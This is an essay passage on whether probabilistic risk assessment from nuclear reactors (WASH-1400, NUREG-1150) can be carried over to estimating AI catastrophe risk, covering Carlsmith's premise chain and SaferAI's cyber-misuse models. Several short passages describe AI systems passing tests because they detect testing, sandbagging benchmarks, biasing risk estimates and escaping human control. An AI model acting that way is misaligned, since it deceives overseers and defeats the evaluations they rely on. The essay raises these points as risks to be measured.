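In one of the committee's examples, Rasmussen's team wanted the probability that three neighboring control rods would all fail to shut down a boiling-water reactor. A single rod failed about once in 10,000 times, so three independent failures would have a probability of one in a trillion. If 1 percent of single failures also disabled the other two rods, the probability would be one in a million. The team treated these figures as lower and upper bounds and took their geometric mean, one in a billion. An arithmetic mean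 would have been about 500 times higher. Lewis and colleagues wrote that the arbitrariness of the procedure "boggles the mind". They preferred an estimate based on operating experience. In 659 reactor-years, one shutdown system had been found not to work, during a test in Germany, which implied a failure rate four to five times the one in WASH-1400.

The committee also doubted that the list of accidents was complete. Rasmussen's team had judged that fires would not matter much. In March 1975, a fire burned through electrical cables at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama. The team calculated that such fires would add about 20 percent to the risk of a core melt, and argued that this fell within the existing uncertainty. The committee remained unconvinced that the contribution of fires, earthquakes and human mistakes that start accidents was negligible. It wrote that no fault tree can be mathematically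 complete, so analysts have to give reasonable assurance that whatever they left out is small.

Where data were inadequate, Lewis and colleagues recommended using the method to map how accidents could unfold and being open about what was unknown, without pressure to produce more than bounds. This seems good advice for AI too, and by that standard the wide range Carlsmith gets from his low-end and high-end inputs is more defensible than his 5 percent. The physicist Frank von Hippel, a member of the committee, was more skeptical than the rest and doubted that anyone could apply the method well enough to be highly confident that core melts were much rarer than experience had already shown.

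*Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review*, from the consulting firm Science Applications, defends the number. It compares the committee's findings with those of the Electric Power Research Institute, the utilities' research body, and concludes that WASH-1400 was at most a factor of four too optimistic and most likely a factor of 12 too pessimistic. It still finds the error bars too small by a factor of 13.

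### The record since 1975

The NRC accepted the Lewis report and told its staff to be cautious with PRA. About two months later, in March 1979, part of the core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. According to the NRC's short history *The Reactor Safety Study* (2011), the accident revived PRA because WASH-1400 had identified small leaks and operator error as important. Lewis and colleagues had complained six months before the accident that the NRC was not giving enough attention to either.

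Three Mile Island cast more doubt on WASH-1400's estimate of how often reactor cores melt than on the report's structure. The committee had counted about 300 reactor-years of commercial experience with the largest reactors. At the estimated rate of one melt in 20,000 reactor-years, the chance of seeing a melt in 300 reactor-years is 1.5 percent. At the top of the error band, one in 4,000, it is about 7 percent.

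More accidents have happened since, at Chernobyl in 1986 and in three reactors at Fukushima Daiichi in 2011. The world's power reactors have now run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years, about 5,000 of them in the United States. The table compares the number of accidents with the number expected at a rate of one per 20,000 reactor-years.

| What one counts | Observed | Expected | Observed rate per reactor-year |
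|---|---|---|---|
| US accidents | 1 | 0.25 | 1 in 5,000 |
| Accidents worldwide | 3 | 1 | 1 in 6,700 |
| Accidents worldwide, without Chernobyl | 2 | 1 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Melted reactors worldwide | 5 | 1 | 1 in 4,000 |

There is a case for each of these rows. Rasmussen's team studied American water-cooled reactors, and Chernobyl was a Soviet design with different physics. The same tsunami knocked out cooling at the three Fukushima reactors, so treating them as three independent trials repeats the mistake with the two pumps. Counting every power reactor in which some fuel melted would add Fermi 1 near Detroit and two reactors at Saint-Laurent in France.

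In every row, the number of accidents is two to five times what WASH-1400 implies, so all the rows fall within the study's error band, though the last only barely. There have been too few accidents for the record to establish much more than this, but it does count against the claim that the study was most likely too pessimistic by a factor of 12. If that claim were right, the rate would be below one in 100,000 per reactor-year, and we would expect fewer than 0.2 accidents worldwide so far.

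A single rate for fifty years also hides changes in the plants. US reactors had one core melt in their first several hundred reactor-years and none in the roughly 4,500 since. The later record can rule out rates above about one per 1,500 reactor-years, with 95 percent confidence, but can't distinguish one per 10,000 from one per million. NUREG-1150, a later NRC study of five plants, advised caution about any calculated frequency below one per 100,000 reactor-years, partly because the calculation leaves out some events.

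### Accidents that almost happened

Core melts are too rare to test a PRA, so engineers also use partial failures, which they call accident precursors. The analyst takes a real failure, such as a pump that didn't start, marks the pump as failed in the model, and calculates the probability that the remaining safeguards would have failed too.

The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Plant Risk Studies: Then and Now* describes the NRC's first study of this kind, published in 1982 and covering 1969 to 1979. The analysts screened 19,400 reports from plant operators, reviewed 529 in detail, and identified 169 precursors, 52 of which they considered significant. Three Mile Island ranked first, with a core-damage probability of 100 percent, and the Browns Ferry fire ranked second. Adding up the probabilities for all the precursors and dividing by the number of reactor-years gives a second estimate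 of the core-damage frequency. For that decade, the result is much higher than WASH-1400's estimate, because Three Mile Island alone adds 1 to the total and US reactors had run for only several hundred reactor-years.

Partial failures can show whether the pumps fail independently. Suppose operators across the industry test such pairs 10,000 times. If the pumps fail independently, operators should expect 20 tests in which one pump fails, and they have only a 1 percent chance of ever seeing both fail together. If a tenth of the failures are shared, they should expect 18 single failures and one double failure. Even one double failure, in a test that endangers nobody, is therefore strong evidence that the independent model is wrong.

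Operating records can also show that the tree itself is missing something. By the time of NUREG-1150, NRC analysts had learned of accidents that begin when a reactor's coolant pump seals fail, of dependencies between systems that Rasmussen's team had not fully recognized, and of new ways for operators to recover. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Plant Risk Studies: Failing the Grade* objects that risk assessments assume plants always comply with safety rules, although operators report more than a thousand violations every year.

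Carlsmith's "warning shots" are the closest thing to precursors in his argument, but his chain has no way to score them. His fourth premise is either true or false, with the threshold at a trillion dollars of damage. If a misaligned system did a million dollars of damage tomorrow, the premise would still be unmet, and the chain wouldn't show how much closer humanity had come to catastrophe.

### Feature by feature

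| | Reactor PRA | Chain of premises about AI |
|---|---|---|
| Known components | Pumps, valves and wiring that appear on drawings | Mostly decisions by people, and AI systems without a parts list |
| Repeated trials | Thousands of tests and starts | Few or none for the later premises |
| Separately testable branches | Most safety systems | Mainly the early premises |
| Closed list of failure modes | Approximately | No |
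| Adversary that adapts | Only a saboteur | Possibly the AI itself |
| System that changes during the forecast | Slowly, through modifications | Yes, and the change is much of what the forecast is about |

Engineers calculate the failure rate of a power grid from the failure rates of its generators, lines and transformers. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) explains that researchers cannot do this for a modern AI system, because they cannot yet divide it into parts with their own failure rates. Carlsmith's chain avoids this problem by dividing up the course of events instead of the system, but engineers cannot test a step such as "developers deploy it anyway" the way they test a transformer.

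PRA also has inputs that nobody has measured. Some are based on how equipment performs in ordinary conditions, though it may behave differently in the heat and radiation of an accident. Others are close to guesses, like the one-in-ten-million annual probability that the pressure vessel ruptures. An error in that guess matters little because rupture is one route among many. Rasmussen's team calculated that a rupture would have to be about 100 times more likely to make a difference. In a chain, an error in any premise changes the answer in proportion, so if Carlsmith's 40 percent for the difficulty of alignment should be 80, his answer doubles.

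The premises about AI are harder to test because later ones describe what happens after earlier ones come true. An operator can test a backup pump without first breaking a pipe, but nobody can observe how people respond to a trillion dollars of damage by power-seeking AI until that damage has happened. Reactors have a milder form of this problem, since it is harder to test how a containment building behaves after a core melt than to test a pump.

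Physics keeps the list of reactor accidents manageable. A large release of radioactivity requires molten fuel, and the fuel melts only if it produces more heat than the plant removes, so analysts can search backward from that one condition. They still missed things, such as the coolant-pump seals. Jackson and colleagues argue that analysts cannot specify and bound AI failure modes in this way, because AI systems are general-purpose and operate in open-ended environments. No known condition is common to every route to human disempowerment, as molten fuel is to every large release of radioactivity from a reactor.

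Even good data are a less reliable guide when an adversary is involved. A pump that starts in 999 of 1,000 tests will probably do about as well in an emergency, if the conditions are similar. A deceptive AI system might pass 1,000 tests because it can tell it is being tested. Wisakanto and colleagues also warn that such systems may find and exploit failure modes that nobody has listed. A saboteur in a nuclear plant would raise the same difficulty, since he would deliberately cause the most damaging combination of failures.

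WASH-1400 rejects the kind of forecast that Carlsmith makes. It says that multiplying one reactor's risk by 1,000 is not a valid way to estimate the chance of a meltdown in the year 2000, because reactors built over the next 25 years would differ from the existing ones. Carlsmith was looking almost 50 years ahead, at systems that nobody had built. Differences among existing reactors also mattered. Lewis and colleagues criticized WASH-1400 for extending results from two plants to about 100 without allowing for the extra uncertainty, and noted that many plants lacked a device that made one type of accident ten times less likely. Wisakanto and colleagues compare the AI analyst's task to modeling "a control system whose logic could spontaneously rewrite itself during operation".

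### The same family, or only a resemblance?

One can argue that chains of premises about AI, such as Carlsmith's six, are crude first drafts of a probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), because the early reactor studies were crude too. WASH-1400 estimated the probability of a kind of accident that had never happened in a commercial reactor. Its analysts broke the accident into steps, used judgment where they had no data, and left out things that mattered. Engineers kept the method and improved what went into it. Jackson and colleagues cite WASH-1400 as an inspiration for modeling AI risk. Wisakanto and colleagues, who adapted PRA for AI, argue that the method is useful when failure data are scarce, provided that assessors use broad bands, such as orders of magnitude, and document their assumptions.

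The opposing view is that a chain of premises uses the arithmetic of PRA without the data or expertise that made it informative. Lewis and colleagues endorsed the method where there was adequate data, or enough technical expertise to supply credible subjective probabilities. They wanted the limits stated even for simple bounds. They worried most about judgments on events nobody had any experience with, and most of Carlsmith's later premises concern such events.

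The second view seems closer to the truth for the chains that exist now, mainly because of how people arrive at the totals. In WASH-1400, as the Lewis committee pointed out, people supplied subjective probabilities for individual steps but not for a core melt. An engineer who thought the resulting estimate of one in 20,000 was too low would have had to find a wrong input or a missing sequence, as the committee did with the control rods. Carlsmith, by contrast, raised his total without changing any of his six inputs.

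## Can AI risk models be built from test scores and incident records?

Several groups have recently tried to estimate AI risk more the way Rasmussen's team estimated reactor risk, by calculating the total instead of having someone supply it. Murray, Barrett and colleagues at SaferAI, an AI safety organization, set out a six-step method for this in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025). They have tested it mainly on cyberattacks by people who use AI.

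Their models estimate expected damage per year, whereas Carlsmith estimated the probability of a single catastrophe. For deliberate misuse, they multiply four factors: the number of attackers, the number of attempts each makes per year, the probability that an attempt succeeds, and the damage per success.

### From a scenario to a range

The modelers start by choosing a scenario, which combines a type of attacker, a type of target and a method. Their categories allow 560 combinations, so they keep only those that are plausible, mostly common in the historical record, and likely to change with AI. They then break the attack into stages that must all succeed, and stop splitting when an expert could estimate each stage.

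The third step is to estimate the baseline, the damage the scenario would do if attackers had no useful AI. These numbers come from incident reports, case studies and other statistics, and a specialist reviews them. To check that the reviews work, the team falsified three of the twelve probabilities it sent to one reviewer, and he objected to all three. This result is encouraging, but it comes from only one reviewer.

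Suppose the records show that 100 criminal groups each make 50 attempts a year, that 5 percent succeed, and that each success costs the victim $200,000. The baseline loss is 100 × 50 × 0.05 × $200,000, or $50 million a year.

In the fourth step, the modelers choose benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks, to measure what AI systems can do, because benchmarks are cheap and work for many systems. They found too few reports of AI incidents for statistical analysis.

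No data connect a benchmark score to the success of real attacks, so the fifth step is to ask experts. The question is roughly what this factor's new value would be if attackers had full use of an AI that could solve a given task but nothing harder. Each expert answers for about five tasks of increasing difficulty, giving a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lies between those two values. The experts answer separately, discuss their answers, and then answer again.

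Suppose experts think that an AI able to solve a certain task would raise the number of groups from 100 to 120, the attempts per group from 50 to 60, and the success rate from 5 to 7.5 percent. Expected damage would rise from $50 million to $108 million, a factor of 1.2 × 1.2 × 1.5 = 2.16. If the records had shown twice as many groups and the experts had scaled their answers to match, the factor would still be 2.16. The records support the $50 million baseline, but the estimated effect of AI comes from the experts.

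The last step is a Monte Carlo simulation. The modelers fit a probability distribution to each expert's answers. A computer then picks an expert at random, draws a value for every factor from that expert's distributions, and multiplies the values. It repeats this many times, and the spread of the products is the reported range. Drawing all the values from one expert at a time preserves some dependence between the factors. An expert who is generally impressed by AI may give high values for every factor, and combining that expert's estimate of the success rate with a skeptic's estimate of the number of attackers would make extreme totals look too rare.

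The range reflects only the experts' uncertainty about average damage, not how much damage could vary from one year to the next. Murray and colleagues think they probably underestimate the total when a few enormous losses account for much of the average, and recommend modeling such losses separately.

### Nine models of cyberattacks

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) built nine models this way in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. The scenarios range from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable governments. The team took the stages of an attack from ATT&CK, a public catalog from the nonprofit MITRE that sorts attackers' actions into 14 types.

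The team considered two dozen cybersecurity benchmarks and rejected most of them, often because they were multiple-choice or used another AI to mark the answers. They kept Cybench, which has 40 puzzles in the style of hacking competitions, and BountyBench, which has 40 real software flaws taken from schemes that pay people to report them. They then estimated the damage for AI as capable as the best systems in October 2025 and for a hypothetical system that could solve everything in both benchmarks.

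At the October 2025 level, expected damage exceeded the baseline in seven of the nine scenarios, and at the hypothetical level, the totals were higher still. None of the four factors explained most of the increase across scenarios, and AI did not consistently help skilled attackers more than unskilled ones. The largest increase at the October 2025 level was for phishing by amateurs. Neither benchmark tests the ability to deceive people, so this result depends more on the estimators' general view that AI writes persuasive, personalized emails than on the scores. Murray and colleagues call all their results illustrative and advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

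In the other two scenarios, government espionage and ransomware against large companies, AI appeared to reduce the damage. The estimators thought that clumsy AI tools might get in the attackers' way, but the arithmetic also contributed. Estimators often narrowed the range of possible damage, which can lower the mean even when their best guess rises. Suppose the baseline damage from one attack is most likely $1 million, with a range of $0.5 million to $13.5 million. The models use a distribution whose mean is (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6, which is $3 million here. If an estimator then raises the most likely damage by 20 percent, to $1.2 million, but gives a range of only $0.9 million to $1.5 million, the mean falls by 60 percent, to $1.2 million.

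### Language models as experts

The team invited 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. Each had to make 50 estimates for a single scenario, ransomware against small companies, and give a range and a rationale for every one. For the other eight scenarios, the team used a large language model, the type of AI behind chatbots, instead of people. They told Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 to answer as each of five invented cybersecurity specialists, and a human expert checked the results for implausible values.

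Both human experts and a language model estimated the ransomware scenario. The language model's probabilities were within 6 percent of the experts' on average, but its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70 percent lower. These gaps compound when the estimates are multiplied. If the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage were each 70 percent lower, their product would be 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or less than 3 percent of the human figure. The experts' estimates of the increase in total damage were sometimes more than ten times as large as the language model's.

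The language model also sometimes gave a lower risk for an AI that could solve harder tasks, which contradicts its instructions, since the more capable AI can do everything the weaker one can. Some of the humans' answers were odd too. One expert gave a value one third of the baseline without AI, apparently ignoring that baseline, and another gave the same estimate for every task linked to a factor.

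In earlier tests, the language model could recognize which tasks were hard, and its estimates changed sensibly when the researchers described a more skilled attacker or a better defender. Its reasoning resembled that of one of two groups of human experts, but nobody knows which group was right. These results don't show that its estimates are accurate.

Claude Sonnet 4.5's score also defined the October 2025 level on Cybench, so an AI was estimating how much damage people could do with abilities like its own. Jackson and colleagues, in their 2026 review of open problems, call this circular and warn that more capable systems might strategically bias such estimates. They do not rule the method out, because human experts are scarce and expensive, but they think it needs much more validation.

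The table traces the main inputs of the cyber models to their sources.

| Input | Source |
|---|---|
| Scenarios and stages | The modelers' choices, with MITRE's catalog and expert advice |
| Attackers, attempts, success rates and damage without AI | Incident data, other published statistics and case studies, with expert corrections |
| AI ability | Scores on Cybench and BountyBench |
| Difficulty of the test tasks | Human solving times for Cybench; a language model's rankings for BountyBench, with an expert check |
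| Effect of AI on each factor | Nine human experts for one scenario; a language model for the other eight |
| New defenses, and safeguards on the AI itself | Left out |

### Capability and risk

The review by Jackson and colleagues came out of a workshop of 22 experts on AI safety, cybersecurity, governance and risk modeling. Some of its authors built the models above, so much of the criticism comes from the modelers themselves. The review sorts the available data into three kinds: experimental results such as benchmarks, historical records of incidents, and expert estimates.

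They regard a capability as a source of risk rather than a risk. A benchmark can show that an AI is able to find a software flaw, but not how many criminals will use that ability, whom they will attack, or how well the victims will defend themselves. The AI would get the same score whether or not companies had fixed their software, but the damage would be very different. Benchmarks are also imperfect measures of capability, since a test that every leading system passes no longer distinguishes between them.

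Historical records have different weaknesses. Databases of software flaws rarely record whether an AI helped to exploit one. As attackers come to use AI routinely, it will also become harder to observe what they would have achieved without it, so the baseline will become less certain. Expert estimates can fill some of these gaps, but Jackson and colleagues say that experts struggle to give informed judgments without tests or incidents to calibrate them.

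The review also criticizes most current models for assuming that their parameters are independent. That assumption is rarely justified, because an AI that is good at one stage of an attack will probably be good at others. But a model with five parameters has ten pairs that could be related, and one with ten parameters has 45. Estimating all 45 relationships may add more uncertainty than it removes.

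The cyber models allow for some dependence, because experts estimate each stage's chance of success given the AI's test score and success at the previous stage. Multiplying these estimates is correct if an attacker can reach a stage only by succeeding at all the earlier ones. The experts probably assume this, although real attackers may repeat stages or take them in a different order. The models don't connect the success rate to the number of attackers, even though more people would presumably try an attack that works more often. They also set the "leak" term to zero, which would normally allow for unlisted routes to success.

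### Bands and thresholds

Wisakanto and colleagues arrive at their broad bands by searching systematically for hazards. Assessors look at a system's capabilities, knowledge, tools and access, and at the parts of society it could harm. They trace routes to harm by working forward from the system and backward from the harm. For each route, they choose a severity level, from marginal to globally catastrophic, and a band of likelihood. A matrix combines the two into one of ten risk levels.

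To choose the likelihood band, the assessors can use a short chain:

P(harmful scenario) = P(capability exists) × P(misuse, given that it exists) × P(harm, given misuse)

If an assessor knows each of three probabilities only to within a factor of ten, their product may be uncertain by a factor of a thousand. For example, ranges of 1 to 10 percent, 1 to 10 percent and 10 to 100 percent give a product between one in 100,000 and one in 100. A range that wide is of limited use to a regulator, but a single figure such as 0.03 percent would hide the uncertainty. The assessor still has to choose the ranges, and another assessor might choose different ones.

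Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, want probabilities for a different purpose: deciding when a risk has become intolerable. AI companies already publish thresholds, but these usually describe capabilities in phrases such as "meaningful uplift" that people can interpret differently. Jackson and colleagues propose a Bayesian network with variables for AI capabilities, attackers' behavior and defenses. The final variable gives the probability that the risk is, for example, low, medium, high or intolerable. New evidence about one variable updates the others.

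Their proposal lets data gradually replace opinion. The modeler treats each expert's estimate as the result of imaginary trials, with more trials for a more confident expert. Suppose an expert puts the success rate of a step at 30 percent, and the modeler counts this as 10 trials with 3 successes. If 20 real trials then produce 14 successes, the new estimate is 17 out of 30, or 57 percent. If the modeler had counted the opinion as 100 trials with 30 successes, the new estimate would be 44 out of 120, or 37 percent. Without real trials, the estimate stays at 30 percent no matter how many imaginary trials the modeler uses.

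A network can also include the shared causes that simpler models leave out, but the number of probabilities it needs grows quickly. A yes-or-no variable that depends on ten other yes-or-no variables needs 1,024 (2¹⁰) probabilities. Standard networks can't contain loops, so they have trouble representing attackers and defenders who keep reacting to each other.

Jackson and colleagues admit that no objective data exist for checking a model of intolerable risk. They suggest partial checks, such as giving a network only the information available before a major incident and seeing whether it would have predicted the incident. They also say that society has to decide what is intolerable, because statistical methods can't settle the question. In their 2026 review, they suggest building several models with different assumptions. Two models' estimates of annual damage might differ tenfold, but if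 the same defense prevents more damage in both, that can be enough to choose it over the alternative. The agreement would be less reassuring if both models relied on the same experts.

### From misuse to loss of control

Murray and colleagues believe their method also applies to loss of control, in which the AI escapes human direction. They point out that these scenarios also have an actor, a sequence of steps and measurable harm. But they had tested the method in depth only on cyberattacks, and they mention in passing that loss of control has no baseline.

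The missing baseline is a serious problem because the method estimates AI's effect as a change from what happened before. If no AI system has ever seized power, the baseline is zero, and multiplying it by 2.16 or any other number still gives zero. The modeler has to supply absolute figures for how many systems would try, how often they would try, and how often they would succeed. The cyber report acknowledges the same problem for amateurs who take up a type of attack that none attempt today. It says modelers would need a different approach for entirely new kinds of threat.

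Biological weapons are an intermediate case. Attacks are rare, but their absence in recent years puts an upper limit on the baseline rate. Thirty years without a certain type of attack would rule out rates above about 10 percent a year, with 95 percent confidence, if conditions stayed the same. The same reasoning provides little reassurance about loss of control, because no AI system was capable of taking control for most of the past thirty years.

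Benchmarks are also less informative when the AI is the actor. In the cyber models, the attackers are criminals, and police records and ransom payments show how often they attack. A score on hacking puzzles is evidence about whether a misaligned system could break into a computer network, but almost no evidence about whether it would try. The AI might also do badly on the tests on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Murray and colleagues note that this would lower the risk estimates in every model that used the scores. They expect that the possibility of tests understating an AI's abilities would outweigh every other parameter if modelers included it.

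The cyber models can at least be checked against real attacks. One predicts that each ransomware group will carry out substantially more attacks once AI systems can solve all of BountyBench, and Murray and colleagues expect the increase to be large enough for security companies to notice. The result would still be hard to interpret, because AI abilities and criminals' habits are changing at the same time. Randomized studies can test individual steps more cleanly by comparing what novices achieve with and without an AI.

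Jackson and colleagues say that loss-of-control catastrophes have not happened and that any near misses are poorly documented. Modelers also have no equivalent of MITRE's catalog showing which stages to include. Researchers could still test some of the steps in Carlsmith's chain, using benchmarks to track how close AI systems are to his definition of APS and experiments to look for power-seeking in existing systems. But his fifth premise, in which a trillion dollars of damage grows into the disempowerment of humanity, has no past cases for step three of the six-step method and no relevant benchmark for step four. A modeler would have to go straight to step five and ask experts.

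## Does every risk model rest on expert judgment in the end?

Reactor analysts also ask experts when they run out of data. If their numbers are opinions too, a reactor study might differ from a chain like Carlsmith's only in having more steps and better documentation. Many professional risk analysts accept that the reactor numbers are opinions.

### Judgment inside a reactor study

The NRC's *Severe Accident Risks* (1990), a study of five nuclear plants known as NUREG-1150, relied heavily on expert judgment. Its analysts had operating records for pumps and valves, but none showing how a containment building would hold up after a core melt. For questions like that, they set up seven panels of three to ten experts from industry, universities, and the NRC and its contractors.

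Specialists trained the experts to state beliefs as probabilities, warned them about overconfidence, and had them practice on almanac questions with known answers. The experts then spent one to four months analyzing the issues in their own way. When they met again, they explained their methods but not their numbers, because people in groups tend to drift toward agreement without noticing. Interviewers questioned the experts, usually one at a time, and the staff averaged the answers with equal weights. Hora and Iman (1989) explain that critics of earlier work had wanted principles like these.

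This is a much better way to collect beliefs than Carlsmith's "I'm going to say", but the results are still beliefs. The NRC acknowledges that because many of the inputs are subjective, the final distributions for core damage and overall risk "must also be considered subjective."

Risk models also depend on judgment when data are plentiful. Someone has to decide which accidents to include, whether another plant's pump failures count, and what shape of distribution to fit. Even averaging experts' estimates requires choosing which mean to use. Colson and Cooke (2017) point out in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* that if one expert puts a probability at 1 percent and another at 99 percent, the arithmetic mean is 50 percent, the geometric mean about 10 percent, and the harmonic mean about 2 percent.

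### Are all probabilities beliefs?

The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti made the more radical version of the argument, in which he held that probabilities exist only in people's minds. A person's probability for an event is the price at which she would be equally willing to buy or sell a ticket that pays one dollar if the event happens. The statistician Singpurwalla calls this a two-sided bet in an appendix to a National Academies report. The bet also shows why a person's credences have to be consistent. If she gives 30 percent to rain and 60 percent to no rain, she would sell both tickets for 90 cents in total and then have to pay out a dollar whatever the weather.

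De Finetti explained why records matter on this view. A person regards a series of pump tests as exchangeable if she thinks the order of the results is irrelevant, so that any two sequences with the same number of failures are equally likely. He proved that anyone who thinks this about an endless series must reason as if the tests were tosses of one coin with a fixed but unknown bias. She will then learn about the bias from the results, unless she was already certain of it. But exchangeability is itself a judgment, because no list of past tests can prove that the next one belongs to the same series.

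Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, defined risk as a set of triplets, each consisting of a scenario, its likelihood and its consequences. They distinguished two ways to express likelihood. A frequency is how often something happens over many trials, while a probability is how confident someone is, given what they know. Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues, in *Risk Analysis and Decision Theory*, identify the second with subjective probability. An engineer uses both when she says she is 90 percent confident (a probability) that a pump fails between 5 and 20 times in 10,000 starts (a frequency). The permanent disempowerment of humanity could happen only once, so there is no record of repetitions, and an estimate of its likelihood rests almost entirely on the analyst's confidence.

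In a 1990 article in *Science*, the nuclear engineer George Apostolakis argued that the subjective theory of probability is the right framework for safety assessment, because analysts have to combine expert opinion with statistics and experiments. *The meaning of probability in probabilistic safety analysis* (1994) argues that the usual reading of these probabilities, as measurements of a physical property of the plant, fits none of the standard philosophical theories of probability. It proposes treating a safety analysis as "a tool for argument, rather than an objective representation of truth".

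Modeling also cannot remove the need to judge how likely the model is to be wrong. Narayanan and Kapoor, following the philosopher Nick Bostrom, point out that a forecaster should allow for this possibility, and they add that no model can estimate the probability of its own failure. Suppose a model puts the chance of a disaster at one in a million. Its user thinks there is a 1 percent chance that the model is badly wrong, in which case the chance of disaster would be one in 1,000. Her total is 0.99 × 0.000001 + 0.01 × 0.001, or about 11 in a million, and nearly all of it comes from her two judgments. If the model had put the chance at one in 20,000, the same allowance would have raised the estimate by only about a fifth, so the argument applies mostly to very small probabilities.

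In this sense, every risk model rests on expert judgment. Some estimates can still be better than others, and one based partly on judgment can be better than one based entirely on it.

### What a thousand trials do to an opinion

Suppose Ana and Ben want to know how often a new type of valve fails. Ana has no idea, so she spreads her belief evenly over every failure rate from 0 to 100 percent, which makes her starting estimate 50 percent. Ben has worked with similar valves and starts at 1 percent.

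Statisticians call such a starting belief a prior. Ana's prior is the distribution Beta(1, 1), and Ben's is Beta(1, 99). As in Jackson and colleagues' proposal for risk thresholds, the opinion counts as imaginary trials, here a failures and b successes for a Beta(a, b) prior, so its mean is a / (a + b). After n real trials with k failures, the estimate becomes

(a + k) / (a + b + n)

| Real trials | Failures | Ana's estimate | Ben's estimate | Ana's divided by Ben's |
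|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50% | 1% | 50 |
| 10 | 0 | 8.3% | 0.9% | 9 |
| 100 | 1 | 2.0% | 1.0% | 2 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 1.1% | 1.0% | 1.1 |

Ana and Ben both begin with one imaginary failure, so the ratio of their estimates is always (100 + n) / (2 + n), however many valves fail. After 1,000 trials the ratio is about 1.1, so their starting opinions hardly matter. They are still using judgment, because they both assume that the trials are exchangeable and that the next valve will be like the tested ones. Without any trials, their estimates would stay fifty-fold apart, even though neither has made a mistake.

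Data don't always bring estimates together this quickly. Cleo is so sure the valves are reliable that her prior is Beta(1, 99,999), equivalent to one imaginary failure in 100,000 trials. After the real trials, her estimate is only about 0.011 percent, roughly a hundredth of Ben's. But under her prior, the chance of ten or more failures in 1,000 trials was about one in 10²⁰. That is a strong reason for her to abandon the prior, although applying the formula only updates it.

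Reactor analysts try to keep judgment for questions on which Ana and Ben would still disagree. In NUREG-1150, the NRC's analysts took most failure rates from a database of operating experience at all commercial plants, but used a plant's own figures where they differed significantly. They gave a question to an expert panel only when it mattered to the risk and there were no widely accepted data. Two of the seven panels dealt with how often accidents would damage the core, covering six issues in total, and the other five dealt with what would happen afterward. So the core-damage frequency in such a study has much better support than the estimates of what a melted core would do to the public, even though both come from the same calculation.

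The space shuttle is a harder case because there were far fewer flights than pump tests. In *How Useful is Quantitative Risk Assessment?*, Apostolakis (2003) responds to critics who cited old studies that apparently put the chance of losing a shuttle as low as one in 100,000 flights. By then, NASA had lost two shuttles in 113 flights. At the old rate, the chance of two or more losses would have been less than one in a million. An early quantitative risk assessment had given a range from one in 230 to one in 76, with 90 percent confidence, which makes the chance of two or more losses about 9 percent at the low end and 44 percent at the high end. The observed rate of one in 57 is outside that range, but Apostolakis fairly calls the range the right order of magnitude. Analysts used judgment to produce both estimates, but the 113 flights discredited only the older one.

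Apostolakis also lists things that risk analysts had chosen not to quantify. He praises them for not rushing to give digital software a failure rate based on dubious assumptions, and thinks it will be a very long time, if ever, before they can model how an organization's safety culture affects its crews. Anyone estimating the probability of AI catastrophe faces both problems, since the outcome depends on how a piece of software behaves and how careful its developers are. He also insists that decisions should be risk-informed rather than risk-based, meaning that regulators should weigh the numbers alongside older safety rules and never rely on the numbers alone.

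### Extrapolating to a large asteroid

Shuttles and valves fail often enough for us to count their failures, but nobody has recorded an asteroid impact that caused a global catastrophe. A useful estimate of that risk is still possible, and Narayanan and Kapoor treat asteroids as their exception among existential risks.

Scientists have observed thousands of small impacts, and impacts become rarer with size in a regular way. Suppose, with invented but not absurd numbers, that four impacts a year release at least one kiloton of energy, and that impacts become eight times rarer with each tenfold increase in energy. Reaching 100 million kilotons takes eight tenfold increases, so impacts at least that large happen 4 / 8⁸ times per year, or about once in four million years.

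The estimate also needs a threshold for global catastrophe. According to Narayanan and Kapoor, researchers can use data from nuclear weapons tests and a few assumptions from physics to calculate how much dust would darken the skies long enough to collapse agriculture worldwide. This involves plenty of judgment. If the true threshold were ten times higher, the catastrophe would be eight times rarer. If impacts became seven times rarer at each tenfold step instead of eight, the estimate would be about one in 1.4 million years, because a small error in the slope compounds over eight steps.

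Still, an analyst can't choose these inputs freely. Assuming that impacts become only twice as rare at each step would predict about one impact of at least a megaton every two years, far more than have been observed. Astronomers can also check these inputs by counting craters and asteroids still in space. Extrapolating from small impacts to large ones works because the same physics governs both. Nobody understands how small AI failures relate to large ones well enough to do the same. Today's systems may lack the abilities that would make later ones dangerous, and people may learn from small failures as they respond to them.

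A reader commenting on the essay argues that AI risk lacks the natural baseline that asteroid risk has. One can estimate the risk from asteroids without any human intervention and then ask how much a deflection program would reduce it, but without human activity there would be no AI. Even a baseline of "AI without safety work" is hard to define, since companies work on control to make their products do what customers ask. The commenter thinks climate forecasters have an easier time because a world without mitigation is fairly simple to describe. The commenter's conclusion that the probabilistic approach is useless for AI seems too strong, since a forecast can include whatever people are likely to do. But what to assume about people's behavior is another choice on which two analysts could differ without either being wrong.

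### Three tests

If every estimate contains judgment, it is more useful to ask how tightly the evidence constrains an input than to ask whether the input is objective. Three questions help with that:

1. Would another analyst with the same evidence reach a similar number?
2. Could an observation show that the input is wrong?
3. Has anyone scored the method on similar cases?

How closely the numbers in the first question must agree depends on their use. An insurer setting a premium needs closer agreement than an analyst ranking reactor accidents, who can often accept estimates that differ by a factor of three. The agreement also has to come from the evidence. Two analysts may agree because they were taught the same rule of thumb or talked to the same people. Before the Browns Ferry fire, a group of reactor engineers might well have agreed that fires didn't matter much.

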